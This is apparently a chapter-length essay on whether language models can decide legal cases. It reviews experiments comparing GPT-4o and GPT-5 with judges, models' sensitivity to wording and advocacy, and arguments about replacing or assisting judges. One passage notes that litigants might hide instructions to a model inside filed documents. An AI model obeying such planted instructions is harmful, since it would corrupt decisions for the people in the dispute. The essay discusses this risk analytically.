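Researchers who compare a machine with a judge on the same case need a way to know which answer is right. In bail cases they can see what released defendants went on to do, so the early comparisons tested prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to train a model that predicted who would miss court, the only risk New York law let judges consider. In their simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number jailed by up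 to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. For defendants whom judges had jailed, the researchers estimated outcomes from similar people who were released. They also checked the model using differences between lenient and strict judges, the remedy for selective labels described earlier.

But a bail model only predicts what a defendant will do. It doesn't read statutes or weigh opposing lawyers' arguments. Language models can attempt both, and researchers have begun testing them on problems that judges decided in earlier experiments.

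### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one. A tribunal had convicted a Yugoslav general of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the general's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received an earlier decision that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, while the others received one that didn't, which favoured upholding it.

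The researchers also varied the defendant. Some judges read about a man who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and others about a man who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Legally, neither description should have mattered. Yet the rates at which judges upheld the two convictions differed by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

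Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 law students, who, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and not their sympathies. The judges' result is probably not due to the small American sample, because Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

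Posner and Saran (2026) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025. They ran the model 25 times on each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, the model upheld it in 49 of 50 runs, compared with about 65% of the judges. When the defendant was also sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges. The defendant's character made no significant difference to the model's decisions. The model was less consistent when the precedent favoured reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards upholding convictions.

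This experiment shows which facts influence a decision-maker, but it can't show who was right. The precedent was persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. Posner and Saran add that remorse might bear on what the defendant had intended, which would make it legally relevant. GPT-4o also had easier material to work from than the judges. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for the model to process, so the researchers had it summarize the judgment and the precedent and decide from the summaries. Any detail missing from a summary couldn't affect the result.

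In the 2025 version of *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran report that they tried to make the model decide more like a judge by changing its instructions, but failed. They suspect that it learned from what judges write, which leaves out some of what influences them. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The judges said nothing about the defendants, which suggests that people's stated reasons may not be what produced their decisions either.

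### A car crash between two states

Posner and Saran's next experiment has a clearer right answer. In it, a man crashes a car and badly injures his friend, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) designed the case and gave it to 61 federal judges. In every version, the crash happened in one of two states, both friends lived in the other, and the case came before a court in a third, either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, which is a looser test that leaves more to the judge. It applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers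 took to be the state where both friends lived. Wyoming and South Dakota law therefore always led to opposite answers. The researchers also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same papers, 25 times for each of the eight versions. It chose the correct law in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, and with two possible answers a coin would do about as well. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges' results vary a good deal between versions:

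| Court | Place of crash | Friends' home | Correct law | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, with cap | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, with cap | 6 of 23 |

Judges applied the Kansas cap in 9 of the 28 cases where it was the correct result and in 10 of the 33 where it wasn't. Overall, the law made almost no difference to how often they capped damages. They did better under Wyoming's rule, getting 10 of 13 cases right, than under South Dakota's standard, getting 22 of 48 right. The Wyoming group had only 13 judges, so Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

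### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows only one correct answer. The legal text behind the standard says that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and it lists other connections to consider, such as where the injury happened. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the friends had rented the car there and the injured woman was treated there. If that was a permissible use of judgment, the 52% figure understates how well the judges applied the law.

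They also suggest that some judges avoided the cap because they thought it unjust. The file described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cost her half a million dollars. Judges capped the damages in 31% of cases, but under the researchers' reading of the law they should have done so in 46%. According to Klerman and Spamann's summary in Lutzi's blog post *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), the judges leaned somewhat towards the injured woman under both tests. Posner and Saran connect this to legal realism, the view that judges respond to morality and policy as well as to rules, and that this may be part of why the law develops and keeps public support. The next section discusses whether a machine should imitate them.

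Mistakes explain at least as much of the judges' departure from the law as a sense of justice does, though. Of the 26 South Dakota decisions counted as wrong, 14 came with an opinion saying that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away after the crash, but what matters legally is where people lived when it happened, so this was a mistake even under a flexible standard. In Wyoming, by contrast, both judges who refused to apply Kansas law cited a public policy exception to avoid the cap, so they seem to have departed from the rule on purpose.

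Excluding the South Dakota cases, the judges got 10 of 13 right and GPT-5 got 100 of 100. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to catch an error about who lived where. We can fairly conclude that GPT-5 was more reliable than a judge working alone and in a hurry at finding the right test and applying it to agreed facts.

### One problem, 200 times

The 200 runs were 25 repetitions of each of eight versions of one dispute, which Posner and Saran compare to questioning the same individual repeatedly. The runs are good evidence that GPT-5's answer to this dispute is stable, but they provide very little evidence about how it would decide other disputes. If the runs had been 200 separate cases, the same results would have shown with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1.5%.

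The other models varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose the correct law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in only 50%. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, so a buyer who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors. It probably applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of what the court's own rule required.

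Some of the weaker models also avoided the cap, as the judges had. In a third of its wrong decisions on one version of the case, GPT-4o gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never did this, which suggests that models became stricter about rules as they improved. All of these models now have successors, and an office can't assume that the newer models behave the same way.

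### Law and fairness

The crash case tests how decision-makers act when told to apply the law. Many officials have the harder task of weighing a rule against the circumstances of the person in front of them. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a study from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short written cases and covered about 50,000 decisions.

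People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When the researchers told them to apply the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding for themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

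Suppose a benefits rule gives claimants 30 days to apply, and one of them misses the deadline by a day because she was in hospital. On these results, a model would probably refuse her if told to apply the rule, and probably accept her if told to be fair. While a caseworker chooses between the rule and fairness one claimant at a time, whoever writes the model's instruction would be choosing for every late claimant at once, perhaps without realising it.

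The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next. That is an advantage because claimants with identical files ought to get the same answer. But a harsh reading by a model affects everyone whose case it decides, not just the people who come before one harsh judge. Katz and Zamir regard greater consistency as generally good, but with drawbacks.

Machines can't be given an accuracy score like GPT-5's 100% on cases that have no demonstrably correct answer. *AI and the Law*, a research summary from the same university, proposes judging them on consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness as well as accuracy. It also describes a contract experiment in which people sometimes gave up their rights, or shared a loss, when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

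Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, another test that calls for judgment. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study by Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel, who found that chatbots came close to human judgments of reasonableness in some areas and showed worrying trends in others.

### Wording, advocacy and manipulation

A judge should give the same answer however a question is phrased. Posner and Saran review several studies in which language models didn't. Choi found that models were highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and disagreed substantially with one another. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win a series of hypothetical disputes. Some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions, even though the wording was identical and the researchers had set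 the models' randomness to zero.

In the crash case, by contrast, GPT-5 gave the same answers after Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and which facts they had varied. This was only one rewording of one problem, tested on a newer model. Still, the difficulty of the question probably matters as well as the age of the model, because small changes in wording can change the outcome of a close case but have little effect when the rule is clear.

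Close cases may also be the ones in which people consult a model. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, after dictionaries had failed to settle the question. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that the chatbots' answers were less stable than they looked, which a chat window hides by showing one answer at a time. They suspect that judges will turn to AI most when they are unsure, which may be when it is most likely to fail.

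Litigants will also try to change the model's answer. Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports an experiment by Suttle and Lillis on real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. One AI model argued for each side and a third acted as judge. Across 20 combinations of models, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and in some pairings it won more than 90%. If advocacy made no difference and each model argued both sides equally often, the stronger advocate would win about half. Larger models were somewhat harder to sway, but the quality of the argument affected every model's rulings.

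As Suttle points out, a judge has to be open to argument, or there would be no reason to hear the parties. Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, so these figures can't show that machines are easier to persuade than people. They do show a risk for a small claims court, where a company with an expensive model might face a tenant with a free one.

One danger Newsom listed is that lawyers and litigants may try to manipulate the models. A party might hide an instruction to the model in a document, or cite a case that doesn't exist. Courts already receive a growing number of filings with citations that an AI invented, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments used genuine cases and statutes, so neither tested whether a model would notice a false one.

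### Facts, witnesses and full case files

Both experiments also supplied the facts. The war-crimes appeal came with an agreed statement of facts. In the crash case, a previous judge had supposedly made all the findings, including the value of each injury, before falling ill. The file also contained the full text of every source the parties cited. GPT-5 didn't have to find the law, decide whom to believe or notice that a document was missing.

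The same limit applies to a Stanford study that Toohey (2026) describes in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. Sixteen law professors graded answers to 40 questions about contract law without knowing who had written them, and they preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The study tested how well the AI explained contract law, but a judge in a contract dispute may spend most of the trial working out what the parties said to each other.

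Real files are also much larger. In Judicature, a journal about courts, a federal judge describes testing whether generative AI could find documents and summarise testimony in the record of a challenge to a Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. These tasks are less demanding than deciding the case. A summary can leave out the hesitation or contradiction that would make a judge doubt the witness. To test how well a model judges credibility, researchers would need cases in which somebody later established who had told the truth, and those are rare.

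Even in simple cases, a decision can be wrong because the facts are wrong. The benefits office's machine applied the income limit correctly when it refused the cook, but it had misread her back pay. A model with GPT-5's perfect score on the crash case would also have refused her if given the same income figure.

### Setting a threshold from these results

The results support a trial of automated decisions where the rule is settled, the parties agree on the facts and everything relevant is in writing. They aren't enough to set the confidence threshold at which a machine could decide alone. Under the earlier formula, that threshold depends on how often the human reviewer is wrong. If judges err in 3 of 13 cases under a clear rule, and a review costs 2% as much as a wrong decision, the threshold is 75%. But with so few judges, their true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%, which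 would put the threshold anywhere from 93% to 44%. An office would have to measure its own reviewers' error rate on its own cases.

The office should send a case to a person if the machine's answer is unstable. To test this, it could repeat the question, reword it, reverse the order of the parties' arguments and ask a second model. These checks should catch many of the close cases, but they will miss cases where every version gives the same wrong answer.

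It will also miss cases where a person would have made an exception. A model told to follow the law may reject the hospital patient's late claim twenty times out of twenty, and the office would record that as complete confidence. For rules that require officials to weigh circumstances, the office would do better to choose which claims go to a person by type of claim, regardless of the machine's confidence.

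## Should machines replace legal decision-makers or only assist them?

GPT-5's perfect score on the crash case leaves open whether a machine should replace a judge or assist her. People may want more from a legal decision than the right answer. And a judge who gets a machine's answer with every file may gradually stop deciding for herself, so a machine meant to assist her could end up replacing her without anyone having chosen that.

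Two invented cases will help test the arguments. In one, a tenant sues her former landlord for a £900 deposit, which he kept because of a stain on the carpet. In the other, separated parents ask a court to decide where their seven-year-old daughter should live, because the mother has a job offer 200 miles away.

### Volokh's contest

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that courts should accept a machine as a judge once its opinions are good enough, however it produces them. Volokh would test this by having the machine and perhaps ten human judges write opinions on the same ten cases, which a panel of experts would rate without knowing who wrote them. The machine would pass if it did at least as well as the average human in the pool it would replace. A small-claims machine would compete with ordinary small-claims judges, and a machine for the Supreme Court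 with experienced appellate judges.

The panel would judge the machine's opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh starts with a machine that can write winning arguments for lawyers on either side. It could write the best case for the tenant and the best case for the landlord, compare them, and write an opinion for the side with the more persuasive case. If that opinion persuades the experts, they have concluded that its result is correct. Volokh points out that judges already write to persuade, and that trial judges in Pennsylvania end their opinions by asking the appeal court to affirm them. The test covers only the law and its application to the facts. Whether the stain was there before the tenant moved in is a question of fact and needs a different test.

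In 2019 this was a thought experiment, and Volokh accepted that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Programs now do so every day. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, said in an August lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), that colleagues find many AI-drafted arguments from people without lawyers better than what such people used to file.

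One objection to replacing judges with machines is that a document can read like a judgment even if nobody has judged the case. A judge hears both sides, decides whom to believe and works out the rule's purpose, then writes an opinion that is supposed to give her actual reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a machine would be undesirable as a judge even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because its predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts.

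Volokh answers that we don't ask this of a machine that diagnoses illnesses. If it is reliable, we should use it, whatever we call what it does. This seems mostly right for the tenant, who has lost little if the opinion gets the facts right and its reasons are sound. Human judges' written reasons don't always show what led to their decisions either, as the war-crimes experiment found.

But how a machine reaches its answers matters for cases unlike those in the contest. Experts who have approved ten of its opinions about stained carpets don't know how it will handle a carpet ruined by a flood. If a human judge reasons sensibly about stains, they can reasonably expect her to cope with floods. They have less reason to expect this of a machine, because it may have reached its good answers in a way that fails on new problems. A contest of that size could also miss rare faults.

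Rewarding persuasiveness is also risky, because a machine that has learned to persuade can make a weak result look strong. *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) warns of "Rhetoric's Rise—and Reason's Demise". The organisers could check for this by having the machine write opposite opinions on the same case and giving each to half the panel. If both halves were convinced, their approval would not show which result was right.

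### A right to the machine

Volokh would permit machine judges. Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, goes further in *Automation Rights* and would sometimes require them. Lobel is puzzled that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, even where machines have been shown to do better. Lobel proposes "the right to demand and the duty to deploy" a machine that outperforms people, and in some circumstances a ban on human intervention.

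Aviation already has a rule of this kind. Airliners may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. The pilots give up the controls because the margin for error is small.

Lobel would compare machines with people on six points: performance, access, explainability, traceability of failures, prospects for improvement and liability. Lobel complains that critics examine machines on these points but forget to examine humans. People also tend to prefer whatever is already in place and to overestimate their own performance. In experiments, patients have given up better health care to have a human decide.

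One of Lobel's legal examples is legal scholar Colleen Chien's proposal that states clear old criminal records automatically for everyone who qualifies, instead of waiting for each person to apply. Lobel and Cary Coglianese, who studies administrative law, argue more broadly that government agencies have a constitutional duty to govern well, and so should automate where machines are more efficient and serve public goals better. On this view, an agency could defend a machine much as it defends a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that somebody has tested it.

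Lobel's argument works well for criminal records, where fixed rules determine who qualifies and often nothing happens without automation. It works less well for sentencing, where Lobel says that tools such as the risk score COMPAS reduce racial bias overall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that such tools have at most modest effects on judges' decisions, so any gain in fairness is probably modest too. The argument doesn't apply to the custody case, because no instrument can measure whether the girl would be better off with her mother or her father the way an altimeter measures the height a pilot needs to know. Nobody could show that the machine outperforms the judge, so Lobel's duty to use it would never arise.

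### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq finds no general justification for such a right. It can't rest on accuracy, because machines often make fewer errors than people on the tasks that both can do. It is also hard to base the right on dignity, because a claimant might find a machine less humiliating than having a hurried official, a powerful stranger, inspect her failings and perhaps dislike her. Huq also doubts that the right would restrain powerful institutions, because scattered individuals would have to enforce it one at a time.

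Rejecting a good machine can also do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after residents objected. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower success rate.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Huq uses the phrase to mean a decision by a machine that doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets its industry's common standards, not in its statistical sense. Huq says scholars still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of such a decision.

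A right to a good machine would be worth having, but people would need a way to use it. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. To use a right to sound data, Taylor would first have had to learn that her data was wrong, and for that she needed an official. People with a right to a good machine would therefore still need a person to complain to.

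Huq's proposal is also limited to decisions that an agency makes in large numbers and can test against past data, such as those about welfare claims, hiring and bail. Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and sees such an element in many of the questions courts decide. The 2020 article is mainly about predictive tools. Language models now answer ethical questions as readily as any others, but that alone doesn't justify a court in imposing their answers.

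### Slow justice and no justice

The best argument for replacing human decision-makers in small disputes may be that people hardly have access to them. Suppose the tenant has an even chance of winning her £900, but fees and lost wages would cost her £500. Her claim is worth £450 on average, less than it would cost to bring, so she should give up, and the landlord keeps the money whether or not he was entitled to it. If a machine decided the claim for £10, it would be worth bringing, even if the machine made somewhat more mistakes than a judge. Comparing the machine only with a judge would leave out the people whose claims never reach court.

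Vos expects that once machines prove as reliable as people, many litigants will prefer an answer within minutes, at little or no cost, to one that takes months or years. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* calls the technology "likely irresistible" to courts because they are so overburdened.

The reply is that cheaper decisions attract more disputes. The landlord can use the machine too, and a company with 50,000 tenants could file a claim over every carpet mark. Vos says that people are already bringing more cases because language models help them, and he regards this as better access to justice. That is true as long as defendants can also afford to respond. A tenant who ignores a machine-written claim because she can't understand it may lose even if the claim is wrong.

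Speed also helps the parents less. A faster court would spare their daughter a long and harmful wait, but Vos points out that people need days or months to understand and accept a decision that a machine can reach in seconds. The parents will have to cooperate for another eleven years, and they may keep quarrelling after the case is settled if neither has had time to take in the decision.

### What decisions about people require

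Frank Pasquale argues in "A Rule of Persons, Not Machines" that machines should support professionals, not replace them. In the custody case, software could organize years of messages and school reports, but a judge would still decide where the girl lives.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi explain why human judges might be worth keeping. They reject what they call the Awful Human Argument, which holds that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They argue that machines aren't improved humans, because automated decisions favour what can be counted, and much of what matters about a person is hard to count.

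Many legal decisions also have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but the right length for his sentence depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm may predict whether he will reoffend, though whether he does depends partly on the sentence he gets. The algorithm can't determine how much weight that prediction should have in sentencing.

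Solove and Matsumi even see some merit in inconsistency, since a bias does less harm when judges don't all share it.

Their point about counting is weaker than when they made it in 2024, because language models can now read a teacher's letter or a social worker's notes without first turning them into a score. Their point about values has not weakened. A judge in the custody case has to weigh a settled school life against a parent's better income, and the daughter's own wishes against both, and more data wouldn't settle how much each should count.

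A defender of machines could answer that the judge has no special knowledge of this either, and that another judge might decide the other way. That is true, so accuracy can't be the reason to prefer the judge. The reason has to be that a person should make the choice and answer for it, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have tried to explain why.

### Should those who judge be open to judgment?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base their case for human judges on equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to the effects of such decisions themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be the defendant, which a machine never could. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They expect another argument for human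 judges, that humans catch machines' worst mistakes, to "wear thin" as machines improve.

Human judges don't always meet this ideal. A well-paid judge who owns her home is unlikely ever to need a deposit back to pay for her next flat. But the argument requires only that the roles could in some meaningful sense be reversed, not that the odds are equal. That is easier to believe of a judge who has children and could divorce.

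Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversibility matters because it serves other ends. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own decisions before a democracy can trust them, but machines might serve the same ends in another way. One could, for example, require the legislators who approve a machine's rules to be subject to them. That would discourage cruel rules, but it wouldn't make anybody hesitate over an individual case.

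*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Mercy here presumably means that someone with the power to impose the full penalty recognises herself in the person in front of her and holds back. A program could reduce the penalty in one case in twenty, but that would not be mercy in this sense.

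Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. Both positions can be correct, since a legal system that could never show mercy would be worse than one that sometimes did, even if no defendant has a claim to it. But this supports human judges mainly where somebody faces punishment. In the tenant's claim for her £900, any mercy the judge showed the landlord would be at the tenant's expense.

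The tenant might need equity, the power to depart from a rule where applying it would be unfair. Like the benefits claimant described earlier, she may have missed a deadline because she was in hospital. A machine told to apply the law might well refuse her, so a person should be able to make exceptions. That doesn't require a person to decide every ordinary claim. A legislature could write the common exceptions into the rules and send anyone who pleads an uncommon one to a judge.

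### Mixed systems and the frozen carpet

Solove and Matsumi also doubt the case for a partnership in which the machine supplies speed and the judge supplies values and exceptions. They call it the Better Together Argument and say that nobody has yet produced a workable plan for such a partnership. Rebecca Crootof, one of the three scholars behind the MABA-MABA warning, adds a problem that would remain even if each judge used the machine well.

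Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that mixing human and machine decisions in courts can make the law harder to change. Judge-made law already changes slowly, as judges depart a little from earlier cases. When engineers turn today's rules and procedures into software, they make those rules and procedures more permanent. The law may then stagnate, and the courts may lose legitimacy as the law becomes less suited to how people live.

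The tenant's claim shows how this could happen. Suppose judges have always made tenants pay for wine stains, but landlords now usually fit cheap carpets that can't be cleaned. A judge who thought about it might decide that such stains are ordinary wear. The machine, trained on the old cases, drafts a decision in the landlord's favour, and the judge signs it. Her decision then becomes training data for the machine's next version. After a few rounds, the old answer looks better supported than before, although no judge has reconsidered it since the carpets changed.

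Huq responds to such worries by arguing that law can stay open to revision without a human deciding each case. A legislature could review the rules every few years, though legislatures seldom get round to minor matters such as carpets. A court could also randomly set aside one claim in twenty for judges to decide without the machine, and train later versions only on those decisions. It would then find out when judges had begun to decide differently from the machine. Crootof thinks such features should be built in now, before the design of these systems settles.

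### Does assistance last?

Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* reports that in 2023 US Chief Justice John Roberts predicted human judges "will be around for a while". He is probably right, but it is less certain that judges will keep making the decisions issued under their names.

Vos says he finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in this area. He put the question to several chatbots, and every answer was that machine-made decisions might infringe the rule of law but assisted decisions don't raise the same issues. He isn't convinced, because a machine can produce advice far faster than a judge can check it. If a judge is given 1,000 decisions, he says, pressure of time and money will "inevitably" lead her to approve the machine's recommendations. Morison and Harkens (2019) had already warned against treating semi-automated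 justice as a way to avoid the problems of full automation.

Some arithmetic shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose a small-claims judge works 150 hours a month. On each claim, she spends 90 minutes reading the papers and hearing the parties, and 30 minutes writing.

| How the judge works | Time per claim | Claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| Decides and writes alone | 2 hours | 75 |
| Reads and hears everything, then edits a machine's draft in no time at all | 90 minutes | 100 |
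| Reads only the machine's draft | 9 minutes | 1,000 |

A machine that leaves the decision-maker's judgment intact can raise her output by at most a third. Large savings come only when she stops reading the papers and hearing the parties, the work that made the decision hers. A government that buys the machine to clear a backlog will be disappointed by 100 claims a month, and the obvious way to get more is to give her more files. That can leave her too little time to judge each claim herself, so the machine in effect replaces her without anyone having decided that it should.

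Rules that limit how much a judge may rely on a machine are a weak safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges see a COMPAS score but not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could safely stay in the community. The court also required warnings about the tool's limits. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which the same warnings had no significant effect on people's decisions.

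Improving the machine also weakens the case for keeping the human reviewer. The benefits office's figures showed that the same overrides can reduce one machine's errors but add to those of a better machine. So the reviewer is under pressure to check less while her checks still help, and once they stop helping, accuracy becomes a reason to remove her.

Volokh welcomes this progression, which he calls the AI Promotion. A firm makes a junior lawyer a partner once it trusts her judgment, and a court could similarly promote a machine once judges consistently find its drafts persuasive enough to adopt. But a judge with nine minutes per claim will adopt nearly everything, good or bad, so a machine could be promoted because she did not check its drafts carefully. Courts could borrow a better test that Volokh proposes for lawyers' briefs, in which a panel compares the machine's unedited work with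 work that a human has edited, without knowing which is which. If the panel finds no measurable difference, the editing may no longer be worth paying for.

That test has to be large enough to find rare but serious errors, and somebody has to run it while good editors still exist. Volokh notes that if machines replace all junior lawyers, some decades later there may be nobody left who can edit a machine's legal work. The comparison would then favour the machine even if it had not improved.

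Volokh also offers a way to draw Vos's line, by distinguishing a judicial assistant that writes the opinion after the judge has told it the result from a more advanced one that proposes the result. A court could allow machines to do research, build chronologies, calculate interest and write up decisions, but forbid them to suggest an outcome before the judge has recorded her own. This rule would be hard to enforce. Vos observes that the programs judges use for research can also answer the ultimate question in the case, and he thinks it possible, even likely, that some judges will be tempted to use them outside the official guidance.

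Assistance is probably a temporary stage wherever the human's job is to check the machine's answer, but it can last where the human does something else. A judge in a custody case meets both parents, may hear from the child, chooses between goods that nobody can rank for her, and has to explain her decision to the people who will live with it. A more accurate machine doesn't make any of that work redundant, but a court could still lose it by cutting the hearing to 20 minutes because the machine had already summarised the file.

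### Consent

Vos would let machines decide cases where the parties freely give informed consent. He sees no apparent reason of principle to stop competent businesses from choosing a machine. He thinks courts may have no right to impose one without the parties' agreement. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks a machine can probably never be one, though he notes that some disagree. He is more confident that the right to a human judge is part of the constitutional settlement in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases, so only legislation could change it.

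In an earlier lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Vos predicted that the parties' acceptance of machine decisions in routine cases would "rapidly become automatic". He suggests personal injury damages as an early candidate, because setting them mostly involves comparing the injury with recent awards.

But the tenant may not be free to refuse the machine. If the court offers her a decision by machine today or by a judge in 14 months, and her next landlord wants a deposit now, she will take the machine whatever she thinks of it. Her landlord may also have put a clause in the lease committing her to the machine before any dispute arose. Her consent is meaningful only if she gives it after the dispute arises, knows how often the machine is wrong about claims like hers, and can get a judge within a tolerable time. The court therefore has to keep enough judges for people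 who refuse the machine, which uses up part of the saving.

Both sides must also agree to use the machine. The landlord already has the £900, so if he expects to lose, he will refuse and wait for the judge. The rule is meant to protect people from machines, but it would then mostly help whichever side benefits from delay.

In the custody case, the parents' consent isn't enough. They can give up their own right to a judge, but the decision is about their seven-year-old daughter, who can't consent to that. One parent may also agree out of fear of the other, which is something a family judge is supposed to notice.

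### A machine first, a judge on appeal

Another compromise is to let the machine decide first and give the loser a right to a human judge. The landlord can then no longer block a decision by refusing to take part. This also answers one of Vos's main concerns. He argues that a judicial decision differs from an official's because it is a person's last chance to assert her rights, and that human judges will surely still be needed for final appeals. He leaves open whether every case should keep an appeal to a human judge.

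This could work well for the deposit claim if the judge hears the claim afresh on appeal and forms a view before she reads the machine's decision. Otherwise she will only be reviewing that decision. The court also needs enough judges. Suppose it has ten, who can each decide 75 claims a month, and the machine decides 3,000 a month. The judges can rehear 750, so the system works as long as no more than a quarter of the losers appeal. If more do, the queue will return, and the court will be tempted to restrict appeals or charge high fees for them. Either would deny a judge to the poorer losers, who most need cheap appeals.

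Letting a machine decide first and a judge hear appeals works badly in the custody case, because the first decision changes the facts. If the machine lets the mother move with the girl, the girl will have a new school and new friends by the time a judge hears the father's appeal six months later. A judge who would have kept her where she was might hesitate to uproot her again. The court could suspend every order until the appeal is over, but then the family would gain nothing from the machine's speed.

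### Rules for machines, standards for people

Under the third compromise, machines decide questions governed by fixed rules, and people apply standards such as "reasonable" or "in the child's best interests". This division fits Huq's view of what machines are suited to. It also fits the experiments, in which machines did best when the law was settled and the facts were undisputed.

Most cases contain both rules and standards. A deposit claim may depend on "fair wear and tear", which is a standard, and a custody case contains some plain rules, such as who must receive notice of the hearing. Somebody therefore has to sort the questions within each case, which is itself a legal judgment. If a court lets the machine do the sorting, the machine decides which questions the judge will see.

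Lawmakers can let machines decide more cases by turning a standard into a rule. For instance, they might say that a carpet loses a tenth of its original value every year. If the landlord's carpet cost £800 and was six years old, it was worth £320 when the tenant ruined it, so he must return £580 of the deposit. A machine can apply this rule, and both sides can check the result. The rule will be unfair to the owner of an unusually good carpet, but a small unfairness may be acceptable in exchange for an answer the same day.

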